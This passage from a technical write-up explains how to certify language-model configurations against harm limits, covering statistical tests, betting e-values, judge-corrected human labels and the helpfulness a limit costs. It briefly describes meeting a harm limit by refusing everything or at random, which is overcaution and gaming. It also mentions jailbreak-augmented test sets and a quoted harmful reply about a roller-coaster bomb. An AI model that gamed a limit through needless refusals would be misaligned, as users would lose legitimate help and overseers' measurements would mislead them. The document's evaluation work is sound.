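The difference between the pass marks, 4.15 percent for Pareto testing and 3.83 percent for Bonferroni, overstates the advantage of Pareto testing, because a count from 2,000 prompts is noisier than one from 4,000. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a configuration needs a true share of at most about 3.8 percent under Pareto testing and 3.6 percent under Bonferroni. Testing the 20 chains on all 4,000 prompts also requires about 3.8 percent, without the risk that a learned order is wrong.

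The break-even point has a simple form under Hoeffding's inequality. One test at level δ on n/2 prompts needs the measured share to lie √( ln(1/δ) / n ) below the limit. Bonferroni with m tests on all n prompts needs √( ln(m/δ) / 2n ). The two are equal when

m = 1/δ

For δ = 0.05, giving up half the data weakens the test as much as correcting for 20 tests does. The exact binomial calculation gives nearly the same answer, as the match with the 20 chains shows. The chance of an early stop raises the break-even point further. A team therefore gains little by splitting its data if it has a few dozen configurations, or a structure that reduces its configurations to a few dozen chains. Splitting helps more when the team has thousands of configurations or wants to rewrite prompts freely during the search.

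An even split isn't compulsory. The table shows what a team with 4,000 prompts gets from other divisions.

| Exploration prompts | Test prompts | Most replies above 0.10 | As a share | True share with an 80% chance of passing | Standard error in exploration, at a 4% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 3.80% | 3.4% | 0.36 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 83 | 4.15% | 3.8% | 0.44 points |
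| 1,000 | 3,000 | 130 | 4.33% | 4.0% | 0.62 points |
| Separate data | 4,000 | 177 | 4.43% | 4.2% | Depends on the data |

Exploring on 3,000 prompts looks like a mistake here, because the standard error falls by only 0.08 points while the true share a configuration needs to pass falls by 0.4. Going the other way, to 1,000 prompts, gains 0.2 points in the test but makes the order noticeably worse. This would suit a team whose configurations differ widely in harm, since a rough estimate is enough to sort them. The last row is the best of the four if the separate data resemble the real traffic closely enough to give a sensible order.

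Splitting the prompts saves computation. Exploring 20 configurations on 2,000 prompts takes 40,000 generations. The test half needs replies only from the configurations on the list, so a list of six adds at most 12,000. The total is at most 52,000, compared with 80,000 for testing every configuration on all the prompts. The team can also generate the test replies one configuration at a time and stop at the first one that fails.

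### Guarding against an early stop

Restarts would have let the team certify more configurations in sample B. After exploration and before testing, the team could decide to start once at configuration 1 and again at configuration 4, each at level 0.025. That lowers the mark from 83 replies to 80. In sample B, the sequence from configuration 1 still stops at configuration 3, but the one from configuration 4 certifies configurations 4 and 5. In sample A, the lower mark does not change the result.

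Averaged over many test samples, the benefit is smaller than in sample B. If the results are independent, using two starts raises the chance of certifying configuration 5 from 68 to about 73 percent. Bypassing configuration 3 helps, but the stricter mark makes configuration 5 more likely to fail.

A shorter list is often the better remedy. An intermediate configuration is useful only if a later one fails, and its own failure would end testing before any later one is reached. Configurations 1 and 2 almost never fail, so keeping them adds very little risk and protects the team from ending up with no certified configuration. Configuration 3 adds only 0.04 to the helpfulness of configuration 2, and its apparent safety rests on one noisy count. A team could reasonably drop frontier members that offer a small gain over their neighbour, as long as it uses only exploration data to choose them.

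If even the first configuration fails, the team needs a fallback. *Neuromorphic Split Computing with Wake-Up Radios* (2024), which applies Pareto testing to a wireless design, falls back on a setting so conservative that it meets the limit by construction. A chatbot's equivalent is to refuse every request, which meets any harm limit if refusals score zero for harm.

### The original experiments

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on five text classification tasks, using the BERT speed-up problem described earlier, which limits lost accuracy instead of harm. Three thresholds controlled which words the model dropped, how early it stopped, and which attention heads (parallel components within each layer) it left out. The thresholds had 20, 18 and 18 possible values, which combined to give the 6,480 configurations.

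Pareto testing generally chose cheaper configurations than split fixed-sequence testing or graph-based testing, with the same guarantee. The size of the gain varied a great deal between tasks. These are the average speed-ups over the full model, measured in arithmetic operations, when accuracy could fall by at most 5 percentage points:

| Task | Split fixed-sequence | Graph-based | Pareto testing |
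|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 2.38× | 2.89× | 3.00× |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 1.99× | 4.45× | 4.82× |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 1.50× | 1.59× | 1.59× |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 2.15× | 2.16× | 2.18× |

On film reviews, Pareto testing more than doubled the speed-up of split fixed-sequence testing, but on the two question tasks it made almost no difference. With a stricter limit of 2.5 points, graph-based testing was slightly ahead on both question tasks, while Pareto testing led on film reviews by 4.82 to 1.71. These averages come from only ten random splits, so the small gaps mean little. When the researchers instead limited computation and minimised the loss of accuracy, the three methods performed about equally.

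Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues attribute Pareto testing's advantage over split fixed-sequence testing to configurations that have similar accuracy but need different amounts of computation. An order based on p-values alone can't tell these apart, whereas Pareto testing keeps only those that need the least computation. The team's problem probably has the same feature, since two system prompts can be equally harmful but differ in usefulness. However, the paper's experiments limit the average loss rather than its tail, and they include 32 times as many configurations as the team has. The guarantee still applies to harm, but the team may see a different gain over split fixed-sequence testing.

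An optimisation program can replace the full grid by selecting which configurations to try. On the news task, about 50 evaluations chosen this way gave reasonable results, and more evaluations improved them. Keeping the number of evaluations low matters for language models, because evaluating one new system prompt can require thousands of generations.

### Searching only near the pass mark

Much of the frontier is useless to the team. Configuration 1 will certainly pass but is not very helpful, and a configuration with a 10 percent share above 0.10 will certainly fail. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) concentrates the search on the part in between.

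Pareto testing starts by computing the highest measured loss that can pass the test. In the paper's example, the limit on an error rate is 5 percent, δ is 0.1 and there are 5,000 calibration examples. Hoeffding's inequality then allows a measured error of up to 3.5 percent, while an exact binomial test would allow 4.6 percent. The paper calls an interval around this threshold the region of interest. It covers the losses that a configuration exactly at the threshold could plausibly have on the exploration data, so it narrows as those data grow.

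At the paper's confidence setting, a normal approximation gives an interval of about 2.5 to 5.8 percent around the team's mark of 4.15 percent. This corresponds to exploration counts of 50 to 116, which excludes configurations 1 and 2 and keeps the other four.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts harm and helpfulness for untried settings from those already evaluated. The program then evaluates the setting predicted to improve the frontier most within the region, updates the model and repeats until the budget runs out. The usual Pareto test follows on separate data, so a poor prediction wastes an evaluation but can't invalidate a certificate.

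The 2023 experiments covered four tasks: fairness between men and women in income prediction, robustness of an image classifier to misleading features, the quality of a model that generates images of digits, and the BERT problem again. The guided search beat the alternatives in almost all cases, averaged over 50 random splits. With 50 evaluations, it matched a uniform grid of more than 6,000 points. A version that excluded only the configurations likely to fail did worse, so excluding the overly safe ones helped too.

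The team hardly needs this for its own grid, since 20 sets of generations cover all 200 configurations. It becomes more useful if the team adds decoding settings or tunes them on a continuous scale. System prompts are harder to include because the statistical model relies on similar settings behaving similarly, and there is no obvious measure of how similar two prompts are. A team that uses the method should also test a clearly safe configuration first. A configuration whose true share is right at the pass mark fails about half the time, and if the first configuration fails, the certified set is empty.

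### A graph in place of a single queue

Pareto testing puts all configurations in one sequence, so a failure by one system prompt blocks the later ones, even unrelated ones. Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs*, replace the sequence with a graph. An arrow from one configuration to another means that the first is expected to be more reliable and that its result helps predict the second's. Testing starts with the configurations that have no arrows into them and follows the arrows from there.

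The method finds the frontier on exploration data, as before. It then builds the graph by combining those data with prior knowledge, such as the expectation that longer prompts are more reliable. A ranking model estimates which configurations are likely to be better than others, and a regression selects the links that predict well. The method then tests along the graph using the other part of the data.

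Farzaneh and Simeone's motivating experiment is closer to the team's problem than the BERT work, because it involves choosing prompts for a large language model. The model judges whether film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard dataset, are positive or negative. Longer instructions tend to be more accurate but take more computation, so the aim is to find short prompts that still meet an accuracy requirement. Farzaneh and Simeone report that the graph method found shorter prompts than either *Learn then Test* or Pareto testing.

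That result comes with a weaker guarantee, because the graph method controls only the false discovery rate. This gives poor protection to a user who picks the shortest certified prompt or a team that picks the most helpful certified configuration. The looser criterion may also explain some of the advantage over Pareto testing, since it lets a method certify more on the same data. The experiment limits errors in classifying reviews, so it offers no direct evidence about harmful replies.

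The team can keep the branching structure without the weaker guarantee by using graph-based testing with budgets, as described for the filter chains. This controls the family-wise error rate for any graph fixed before the team sees the test data, including one learned from the exploration half. For example, the team could use the exploration half to pick the two most promising combinations of system prompt and temperature, then test each combination's ten thresholds as a chain at level 0.025 on the test half. Within a chain the counts can't come out of order, so a lucky configuration like number 3 can't block later ones that would have passed. Each chain's mark would be 80 replies out of 2,000. If every threshold in one chain passed, its budget would move to the other chain and raise that chain's mark to 83.

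## Testing while the search continues, and with few human labels

The procedures described so far need a fixed list of configurations and a fixed number of calibration prompts. King's College London (2025) describes this as a practical limit of *Learn then Test* where testing is expensive. Many teams instead stop scoring replies once the results look good enough, or use an automatic prompt optimiser to write new system prompts based on the results of earlier ones. Tests based on betting allow early stopping, but new prompts also need either fresh test data or strict limits on the information the optimiser receives from the old data.

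### Why repeated looks break a p-value

Suppose the team tests one configuration on up to 4,000 prompts. After every 500 prompts, the team runs the binomial test at the 5 percent level on all the replies so far, and it certifies the configuration the first time the test is passed. If the configuration is barely over the limit, each of the eight checks has at most a 5 percent chance of passing it, but the chance that at least one does is roughly 15 percent, by a normal approximation.

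The p-value's guarantee holds when the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Here it does, because the team stops after a lucky run and continues after an unlucky one. The error rate keeps rising with more checks, and a borderline configuration will almost certainly pass at some point if the team continues long enough.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The betting test described earlier for CVaR also works for a quantile limit, and it remains valid however often the team looks. Let Y be 1 if a reply scores above 0.10 and 0 otherwise. Each reply multiplies the bettor's wealth (the stake in the CVaR test) by

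1 + λ(0.05 − Y)

The bet size λ lies between 0 and 1/0.95 and can change with earlier replies. Every bet on an unsafe configuration still loses money on average. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares this to roulette, where a player who gains money on average has shown that the wheel is unfair.

With λ = 0.4, each clean reply multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and each reply above 0.10 multiplies it by 0.62, which undoes about 24 clean ones. An invented run might look like this:

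| Replies scored | Above 0.10 | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 19 | 11.3 |
| 700 | 21 | 30.2 |

The wealth passes 20 between 600 and 700 replies. At that point the team can certify the configuration at the 5 percent level and stop collecting scores.

To see why, suppose the bettor plans to quit as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the configuration is unsafe, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth on quitting is at most the starting stake of 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. Ville's inequality gives the general result that, for an unsafe configuration, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A wealth process of this kind is called an e-process, and its value at any stopping time is an e-value.

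*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) distinguishes anytime-valid tests from always-valid tests. An anytime-valid test lets the team stop whenever it likes and use the wealth at that moment. An always-valid test also lets the team use the highest wealth reached so far. By Ville's inequality, one divided by that highest wealth is a valid p-value at every moment.

This flexibility makes the test less powerful. With a bet of λ = 0.25, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,000 replies if at most 77 of them are above the limit, while the binomial test allows up to 83. Hartog and Lei warn that when the sample size is fixed, the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values. A team that knows it will score all 2,000 replies should use the binomial test.

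E-values recover some power when the team combines several tests. Suppose two finalists have wealths of 30 and 35. Bonferroni and Holm both need at least one wealth of 40 to certify anything. Hartog and Lei test the claim that both are unsafe by averaging the two wealths. The average, 32.5, and both individual wealths are above 20, so their method certifies both finalists. The average must use current wealths, because the highest past wealth is not an e-value. Each wealth must also remain a fair bet given everything the team has seen about both configurations, so the team should score both on each new prompt at the same time.

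Hartog and Lei also prove a guarantee for an error rate chosen after seeing the data. Each repetition scores 0 if the team makes no false claim and 1 divided by the announced error rate if it makes any. The average score over many repetitions is at most 1. With Holm's procedure on ordinary p-values, that average can be infinite.

### Choosing which configuration to test next

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use these wealth processes to decide where to spend a testing budget. The list of candidates is still fixed in advance. Each configuration starts with a wealth of 1, and then:

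1. Choose one or more configurations using all the results so far.
2. Score new replies from them and update their wealths. The other wealths stay as they are.
3. Turn each configuration's highest wealth into a p-value and apply a family-wise correction such as Holm's.
4. Stop when the certified set has reached a chosen size or the budget runs out.

The family-wise error rate is at most δ, no matter which rule the team uses in the first step or when it stops. Another version controls the false discovery rate, but it has the weakness already described for a team that deploys the most helpful member of the set.

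The team can use the same 4,000 prompts for every configuration if each one gets them in the same fixed order and the bets on it depend only on its own past replies. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 configurations, the required wealth is 200/0.05 = 4,000. If every configuration were run through all the prompts, the chance that any unsafe one would ever reach that wealth would be at most 5 percent. This bound holds however the team chooses what to test next, because that choice only determines how much of each run the team sees.

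The experiments used a mostly greedy rule to choose which candidate to test. With probability 1 − ε it chose the uncertified candidate with the highest wealth, and otherwise a random uncertified one. The first experiment used 20 control policies for a simulated running robot, with δ = 0.1 and 5,000 test episodes. As ε fell, the share of reliable policies that the method found under family-wise control rose from 32 to 85 percent.

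The second experiment is closer to the team's problem. Llama 3.3 70B wrote candidate instructions for Llama 3 8B, and an instruction counted as reliable if the smaller model got at most 20 percent of answers wrong. With ε = 0.25, the adaptive method found half of the reliable instructions within 1,000 rounds, while random testing found fewer than 10 percent. At the end of testing, the non-adaptive method had found less than half as many reliable instructions as the adaptive one. The adaptive method also led to shorter instructions at every accuracy requirement.

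These results probably overstate the gain over the best fixed-length test. The non-adaptive benchmark also used p-values from betting, although an exact binomial test would be more powerful for answers that are either right or wrong. The averages leave out tasks on which no instruction was certified. The experiment measured wrong answers, so it gives no direct evidence about harmful replies. In their monograph, Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the method with wireless scheduling.

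The greedy rule also suits the team poorly, because the configuration with the highest wealth is usually the most cautious one. The method would therefore certify the least helpful configurations first and might then stop. Since any rule is valid, the team should instead favour helpful configurations that still have a realistic chance of passing.

Adaptive testing saves the most replies on configurations well below the limit. For small δ, the average number of replies needed is close to the logarithm of the required wealth, divided by the average growth of log wealth per reply. Each of the 20 filter chains has to reach a wealth of 400. At the best bet size, that takes about 490 replies if the true share above 0.10 is 2 percent and about 1,230 if it is 3 percent. At 4 percent it takes about 5,300, more than the team has. A team whose best candidates are all near the limit may therefore do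 better with the fixed-length test.

### Prompts written after seeing the results

A prompt optimiser violates the assumption that the list is fixed. As with prompts rewritten by hand, even a betting test is invalid on calibration prompts whose replies the optimiser has already read. The team can avoid this problem in three simple ways.

**A sealed test set, used once,** is the one-off data split again. The team sets aside 2,000 prompts while the optimiser works on other data, then tests the final configuration on them at the full 5 percent level, with a mark of 83 replies. This suits a single launch, because a second attempt needs new prompts.

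A team can test in successive rounds if the levels of all the rounds add up to at most δ. In each round, it tests its candidate on prompts drawn after it has settled on that candidate. For 12 monthly revisions, an even split gives each month a level of 0.05/12 and a mark of 74 replies out of 2,000. If the number of rounds is unknown, the team can use half of the remaining δ each time, but the mark falls to about 60 by the twelfth round.

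A refundable budget is less strict. The team stakes 0.01 of its 0.05 each month and gets the stake back only if the candidate passes. The monthly mark is then 77, and the team can keep testing until five candidates have failed. Before the first false certificate, every unsafe candidate tested fails, and the team loses its stake. The stakes on unsafe candidates, up to and including the first that passes, therefore total at most 0.05. Whatever the earlier results, each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most its stake, so the chance of any false certificate is at most 5 percent.

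**A holdout with limited reuse.** The team can test several candidates on the same 2,000 prompts if it reveals almost nothing about the results. Suppose it allows ten attempts, reports only "fail" after each unsuccessful one, and stops at the first pass. The ten candidates are then the same ones the optimiser would have produced if every attempt were assumed in advance to fail, so they amount to a fixed list. A level of 0.05/10 for each test is enough, and the mark is 75.

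The argument depends on keeping the prompts, the scores and even the counts secret. If the team also continues after passes, each answer can be "pass" or "fail", and the optimiser could write any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different candidates over the ten attempts, so the mark drops to 63.

For system prompts revised every month, fresh prompts with a refundable budget are the best choice. A product in use already supplies new traffic, and a sample from the current month also reflects changes in what users ask. This requires 2,000 newly scored replies a month, or fewer with a betting test that stops when its wealth reaches 1/0.01 = 100. If the true share is 3 percent, the betting test needs about 940 replies on average. The limited-reuse holdout is useful when the team tries several system prompts within days, before new traffic has built up.

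The team also has to decide whether the 5 percent chance of a false certificate applies to each month's test or to the whole year. If it tests every month at the full 5 percent level on fresh data, each month's test is valid. But if all 12 candidates are barely over the limit and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate during the year is 46 percent. The team needs the budget only if it wants the 5 percent to cover the whole year.

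When traffic changes faster than the team can retest, the team could use a method from Chen and colleagues that adjusts a single setting, such as the strictness of a filter. It makes the setting more cautious after harmful replies and less cautious after clean ones. The measured CVaR of the replies actually sent then approaches the limit or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the data. The guarantee lets the CVaR exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of replies. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.95, the constants in their theorems put this excess at about 0.11 in the worst case after a million replies, which is more than the team's whole limit of 0.10. Their experiments include controlling the toxicity of language models. The method needs a score for every reply, and it doesn't certify any particular configuration.

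### A few human labels and many machine scores

All these tests assume that the scores are right. Human ratings are more trustworthy than scores from a model judge, which may be biased, but they are also much more expensive. Prediction-powered inference uses the human ratings to correct the judge's average score.

For each reply that a person rates, let Y be 1 if the person puts it above the limit, and let J be the judge's verdict on the same reply. The judge also rates r further replies that no person sees. The combined observation is

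q = Y − ρJ + ρ × (average verdict on the r further replies)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the judge. On average the two judge terms cancel, so the expected value of q is the true share of replies that people would put above the limit, however biased the judge is. The betting test uses q in place of Y, with a smaller maximum bet because q can range from −ρ to 1 + ρ.

Suppose people would put 6 percent of a configuration's replies above the limit but the judge flags only 1 percent. If the team used only the judge's flags, this configuration would pass easily. The human ratings show an average gap of 5 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's rate gives an estimate of 6 percent. The guarantee requires the rated and unrated replies to come from the same configuration and the same distribution of prompts, and the human rating to be the standard the team cares about.

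Certification with a biased judge therefore needs more data, but the guarantee still holds. The table gives the approximate average number of human labels needed to certify one configuration at the 5 percent level when its true share is 3 percent. It assumes nine further judge verdicts for each human label and the best bet size in each case.

| Judge | Human labels only (ρ = 0) | Judge at full weight (ρ = 1) | Best weight |
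|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of replies over the limit, wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest | 610 | 350 | 300 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% of the rest | 610 | 680 | 490 |

The good judge halves the number of human labels needed. The weak judge increases that number at full weight but reduces it by about a fifth at the right weight. When harm is rare, a judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how useful it is. Here, a judge that calls every reply harmless agrees with people 97 percent of the time but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

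The team doesn't know the best weight beforehand, and picking it from the results would be another form of selection. R-AutoEval+, from *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025), solves this by betting with several weights at once. In the experiments, it splits the initial stake equally among ten betting strategies, each using a different weight ρ from 0 to 1, and adds up their wealth. The sum is a valid e-process because each part is. In a simulation with a true risk of 10 percent, most of the wealth ended up at a weight of about 0.9 when the judge was right 99 percent of the time, 0.5 when it was right 90 percent of the time, and 0 when it was right 70 percent of the time.

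Park and colleagues prove that the method needs no more human-labelled data, on average, than either human labels alone or the judge at full weight, but only when δ is small enough. The condition comes from the ten-way split, because in the worst case a single bettor has to reach 200 for the total to reach 20, which takes about 77 percent more labels at δ = 0.05. The number of extra labels stays fixed as δ shrinks, so it matters less, and it is usually much smaller than in the worst case because neighbouring weights perform almost as well as the best one.

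Park and colleagues tested the method on language models in two experiments, both measuring task performance. In the first, they looked for the most compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10 percent in performance on trivia questions, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge. When they used the judge's verdicts without correction, the chosen model exceeded the allowed loss, and by more when the judge was worse. The corrected methods stayed within the limit. R-AutoEval+ found smaller models than the other methods when the judge was accurate, and matched the human-only test when the judge was poor.

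The second test chose the shortest of 25 prompt templates using 200 labelled examples, with a Bonferroni correction. R-AutoEval+ consistently found shorter templates than the other two reliable methods. However, the accuracy limit was the strictest at which a competing method could certify any template, so the experiment doesn't show how often a limit set in advance would leave a team with no certified template. Farzaneh and Simeone's own example of this approach is again wireless scheduling.

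Prediction-powered testing works better with yes-or-no harm labels than with CVaR. The share of replies scoring above 0.10 is an average, so human corrections can be added directly to the judge's average. CVaR is not an average, although the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula turns it into one once the team fixes the threshold t. The corrections then depend on how severe the worst replies are, and a small human sample contains few such replies. Even if people score every reply zero, a betting test that uses only human labels needs about 600 labels to certify a CVaR limit of 0.10 at β = 0.95, compared with 59 for the quantile limit. Giving weight to a judge lowers the maximum bet and raises the CVaR requirement above 600. People also agree more easily on whether a reply exceeds a described limit than on whether it deserves 0.4 or 0.8.

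Human ratings apply only to replies from one combination of system prompt and temperature, so rating 400 replies for each of the 20 combinations would take 8,000 ratings. All ten filter thresholds can share these ratings. A team with 1,000 ratings should let the judge alone guide the search, then use the ratings to test two or three finalists. The judge should be a different model from the output filter, because the filter has already removed every reply it would flag.

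## How much helpfulness a certified harm limit costs

A harm limit reduces the helpfulness the team can achieve in two ways. First, it excludes configurations that are helpful but too harmful, however much data the team has. To reduce this loss, the team needs better configurations or a looser limit. Second, the team cannot use some configurations that meet the limit because it cannot prove from a finite sample that they do. More calibration prompts reduce only this second loss.

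### Both costs on one frontier

Suppose one combination of system prompt and temperature has six filter thresholds, from strict to lax, with these invented true values:

| Configuration | Share of replies above 0.10 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6.5% | 0.82 |

Without a harm limit, the team would deploy configuration 6. With a limit of 5 percent and unlimited data, it would deploy configuration 5. The limit therefore lowers helpfulness by 0.82 − 0.75 = 0.07.

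With finite data, the team deploys the laxest threshold that passes its binomial test. Because all six thresholds act on the same stored replies, a threshold can pass only if every stricter one does. The average helpfulness of the deployed configuration is therefore 0.56 plus the sum of each further gain in helpfulness times the chance that the laxer threshold passes. With 4,000 prompts and 20 chains sharing the error rate, the mark is 161 replies. Configuration 3 passes in 99 percent of samples, configuration 4 in 55 percent and configuration 5 in 4 percent. The average helpfulness is then 0.703, which is 0.047 below that of configuration 5.

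The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and numbers of tests. It assumes that the other tests use up part of the allowed error rate but yield nothing better to deploy.

| Calibration prompts | Data cost, 1 test | Data cost, 20 tests | Data cost, 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| 2,000 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 4,000 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.059 |
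| 16,000 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

Using four times as many prompts at least halves the helpfulness lost to limited data. With 4,000 prompts, sharing the error rate among 20 chains, one for each combination of prompt and temperature, loses 0.023 more helpfulness than testing one chain. Testing the other 19 combinations is worthwhile if the team expects them to improve helpfulness by more than 0.023 over the first.

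The helpfulness lost to limited calibration data is also roughly proportional to the slope of the frontier near the limit. Between configurations 3 and 5, helpfulness rises by about 0.054 for each additional percentage point of replies above 0.10. A mark of 161 out of 4,000 is 0.97 percentage points below the limit, so the estimated loss is 0.97 × 0.054 = 0.052, close to the exact answer of 0.047. A team can estimate the slope from exploration data before paying for more calibration prompts.

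### Counting refusals

If a refusal has a harm score of zero, a model that refuses every request meets any harm limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* makes this point about abstaining and adds that too much caution has unnecessary downsides. A harm certificate therefore needs an accompanying helpfulness measure that falls when the model refuses.

A configuration can meet a limit even by refusing requests at random. Suppose 10 percent of a configuration's replies score above 0.10. If the software refuses a random half of all requests, only 5 percent of replies score above 0.10, and the configuration meets the limit. But 10 percent of the requests it answers still get a reply above 0.10.

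The simplest remedy is to average helpfulness over all harmless requests and score each refusal as zero. Suppose one configuration answers 95 percent of harmless requests with an average quality of 0.78, and a second answers 70 percent with an average quality of 0.85. The second looks better when only answered requests are counted, but over all harmless requests it scores 0.60 and the first scores 0.74.

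This requires someone to label which calibration prompts are harmless, since refusing a request for malware should not lower the score. The harm test still uses all the calibration prompts. A team that wants a guarantee about refusals can also set a limit on them, such as refusing at most 3 percent of harmless requests, and test it with the same binomial method. A configuration must then pass both tests.

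### Twenty system prompts for one chatbot

Zollo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the team's problem. They looked for the most helpful of 20 system prompts for a chatbot, subject to a limit on toxicity. The chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11.3 billion parameters, and the user requests came from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. The Detoxify classifier rated each reply on six kinds of toxicity, and the highest rating was the harm score. A separate reward model with 3 billion parameters scored helpfulness.

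The limit required at least 92.5 percent of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower, with δ = 0.05. Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 validation points to compute a Berk-Jones bound for each prompt. They used the same points to find which of the prompts that met the limit had the highest average reward.

The prompt with the highest reward overall exceeded the harm limit on held-out test data, while the selected prompt stayed within it. The two prompts read almost the same. One tells the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other tells it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. At the 92.5 percent quantile of toxicity, the model's reply under the highest-reward prompt suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster. Its reply at that quantile under the selected prompt harmlessly explained what a honky tonk is. With the selected prompt,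 the model refused to answer the roller coaster question.

Zollo and colleagues explain that a team choosing among several prompts must correct its bounds for the number of tests, but in describing this experiment they do not state whether they corrected the bound for its 20 prompts. They list 50 system prompts in their appendix without explaining how they chose the 20. If results on the validation data influenced that choice, the correction should cover all 50.

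With an exact binomial test, correcting for 20 prompts would lower the cutoff for passing from 236 replies above 0.05 to 219, or from 6.7 to 6.3 percent of the 3,500 replies, so it would change the outcome only for a prompt close to the cutoff. The held-out result is direct evidence about the selected prompt whether or not the bound was corrected, though it comes from a single run.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much helpfulness is lost by imposing the limit. Zollo and colleagues plot each prompt's reward against its bound, but they do not quantify the reward given up. The reward model was also trained on data about both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it probably already gives lower scores to some harmful responses. That would make the loss look smaller than it would under a measure of helpfulness alone.

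Two other tests in the paper show how the reduction in helpfulness varies with the task. When a 40-billion-parameter model summarised patients' questions, limiting how unevenly quality was spread across questions led to a different prompt from the one with the best average summaries. On news summaries written by LLaMA 2 7B, typical losses were between 0.80 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be informative. In such a case, selecting a different prompt does not help, and the team needs a better model.

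### Trying again instead of refusing

A filter that refuses meets the harm limit by leaving some prompts unanswered. *Conformal Tail Risk Control* instead discards any reply whose machine-scored toxicity is above a threshold and samples another, which takes extra computation. The method uses human ratings to set the threshold so that the CVaR of the human-rated harm stays under the limit.

If a reply to some prompt passes the threshold with probability q, the model needs 1/q attempts on average to produce one that passes. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the average across all prompts. Suppose replies pass 95 percent of the time on 95 percent of prompts, but only 2 percent of the time on the rest. The average is then 0.95/0.95 + 0.05/0.02 = 3.5 attempts, of which the difficult prompts account for 2.5.

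The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, with 40 replies to each from LLaMA 2 7B. An algorithm removed low-quality and near-duplicate replies and kept at most 32 per prompt. For each threshold, the harm of a prompt was the worst human score among the replies that passed. This is cautious, but it lets the software use any passing reply. The researchers set the threshold on 60 percent of the prompts and measured the results on the other 40 percent. They tried CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35 at β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with δ = 0.05.

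The original Detoxify model, rather than people, rated these replies, and versions retrained on biased subsets of data provided the machine scores. This let the researchers vary the agreement between the two sets of ratings, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

They compared three bounds on CVaR:

| Bound | Guarantee in finite samples | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | Yes | Highest |
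| Berk-Jones band | Yes | Between the two |
| L-statistic | No, only in large samples | Lowest |

All three kept the measured CVaR under its limit. The L-statistic came closest to the limit, and its advantage grew as β rose, because the bands become more conservative further into the tail. Less sampling was needed as the limit was relaxed. At every β, less was also needed as the machine score agreed better with the "human" score, because a better score discards fewer acceptable replies. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but each request needs more sampling.

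Using the L-statistic sacrifices less helpfulness partly because its guarantee is weaker, relying on a large-sample approximation. That approximation is probably adequate here, with 6,000 calibration prompts and β no higher than 0.9.

The guarantee also depends on how many replies the software samples for each prompt. Calibration uses a set number of candidates per prompt, and if none passes the filter, the prompt counts as a refusal with zero harm. If the deployed software keeps sampling past that number until a reply passes, it sends replies that the calibration never scored. A team should therefore set a maximum number of attempts, refuse after that, and calibrate with the same maximum.

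### Experiments on newer models

Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and LLaMA 2 from 2023, so the results of those two experiments are best treated as historical. Papers from 2026 use newer models, but these are still small and open.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a reply while the model is writing it. Each time the model completes a claim, a guard model estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the claim and the model writes it again. The paper then bounds the average risk with the Hoeffding-Bentkus method, using a Bonferroni correction across settings. Because the certificate limits only the average, a small share of replies could still be very harmful.

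The tests used Llama 3.1 models and two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to bypass the models' safety training. Measured risk stayed below the 0.10 limit in every certified setting. Rewriting claims gave a lower risk than generating ten replies and keeping the safest, and took about 7 seconds per request instead of over 40. Storing the guard model's intermediate results reduced the time to under 5 seconds.

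Kang and colleagues describe the outputs as high-quality but report only risk and running time. Because every test request was harmful, a model that refused everything would have scored best. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about helpfulness.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of helpfulness more directly. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be safe. If a candidate for the next token (a word or part of one) would put that estimate below a threshold c, the software rejects it and draws another. If a fixed number of candidates all fail, the software uses the one with the highest estimate.

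Their guarantee limits needless interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. With exact probability estimates, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

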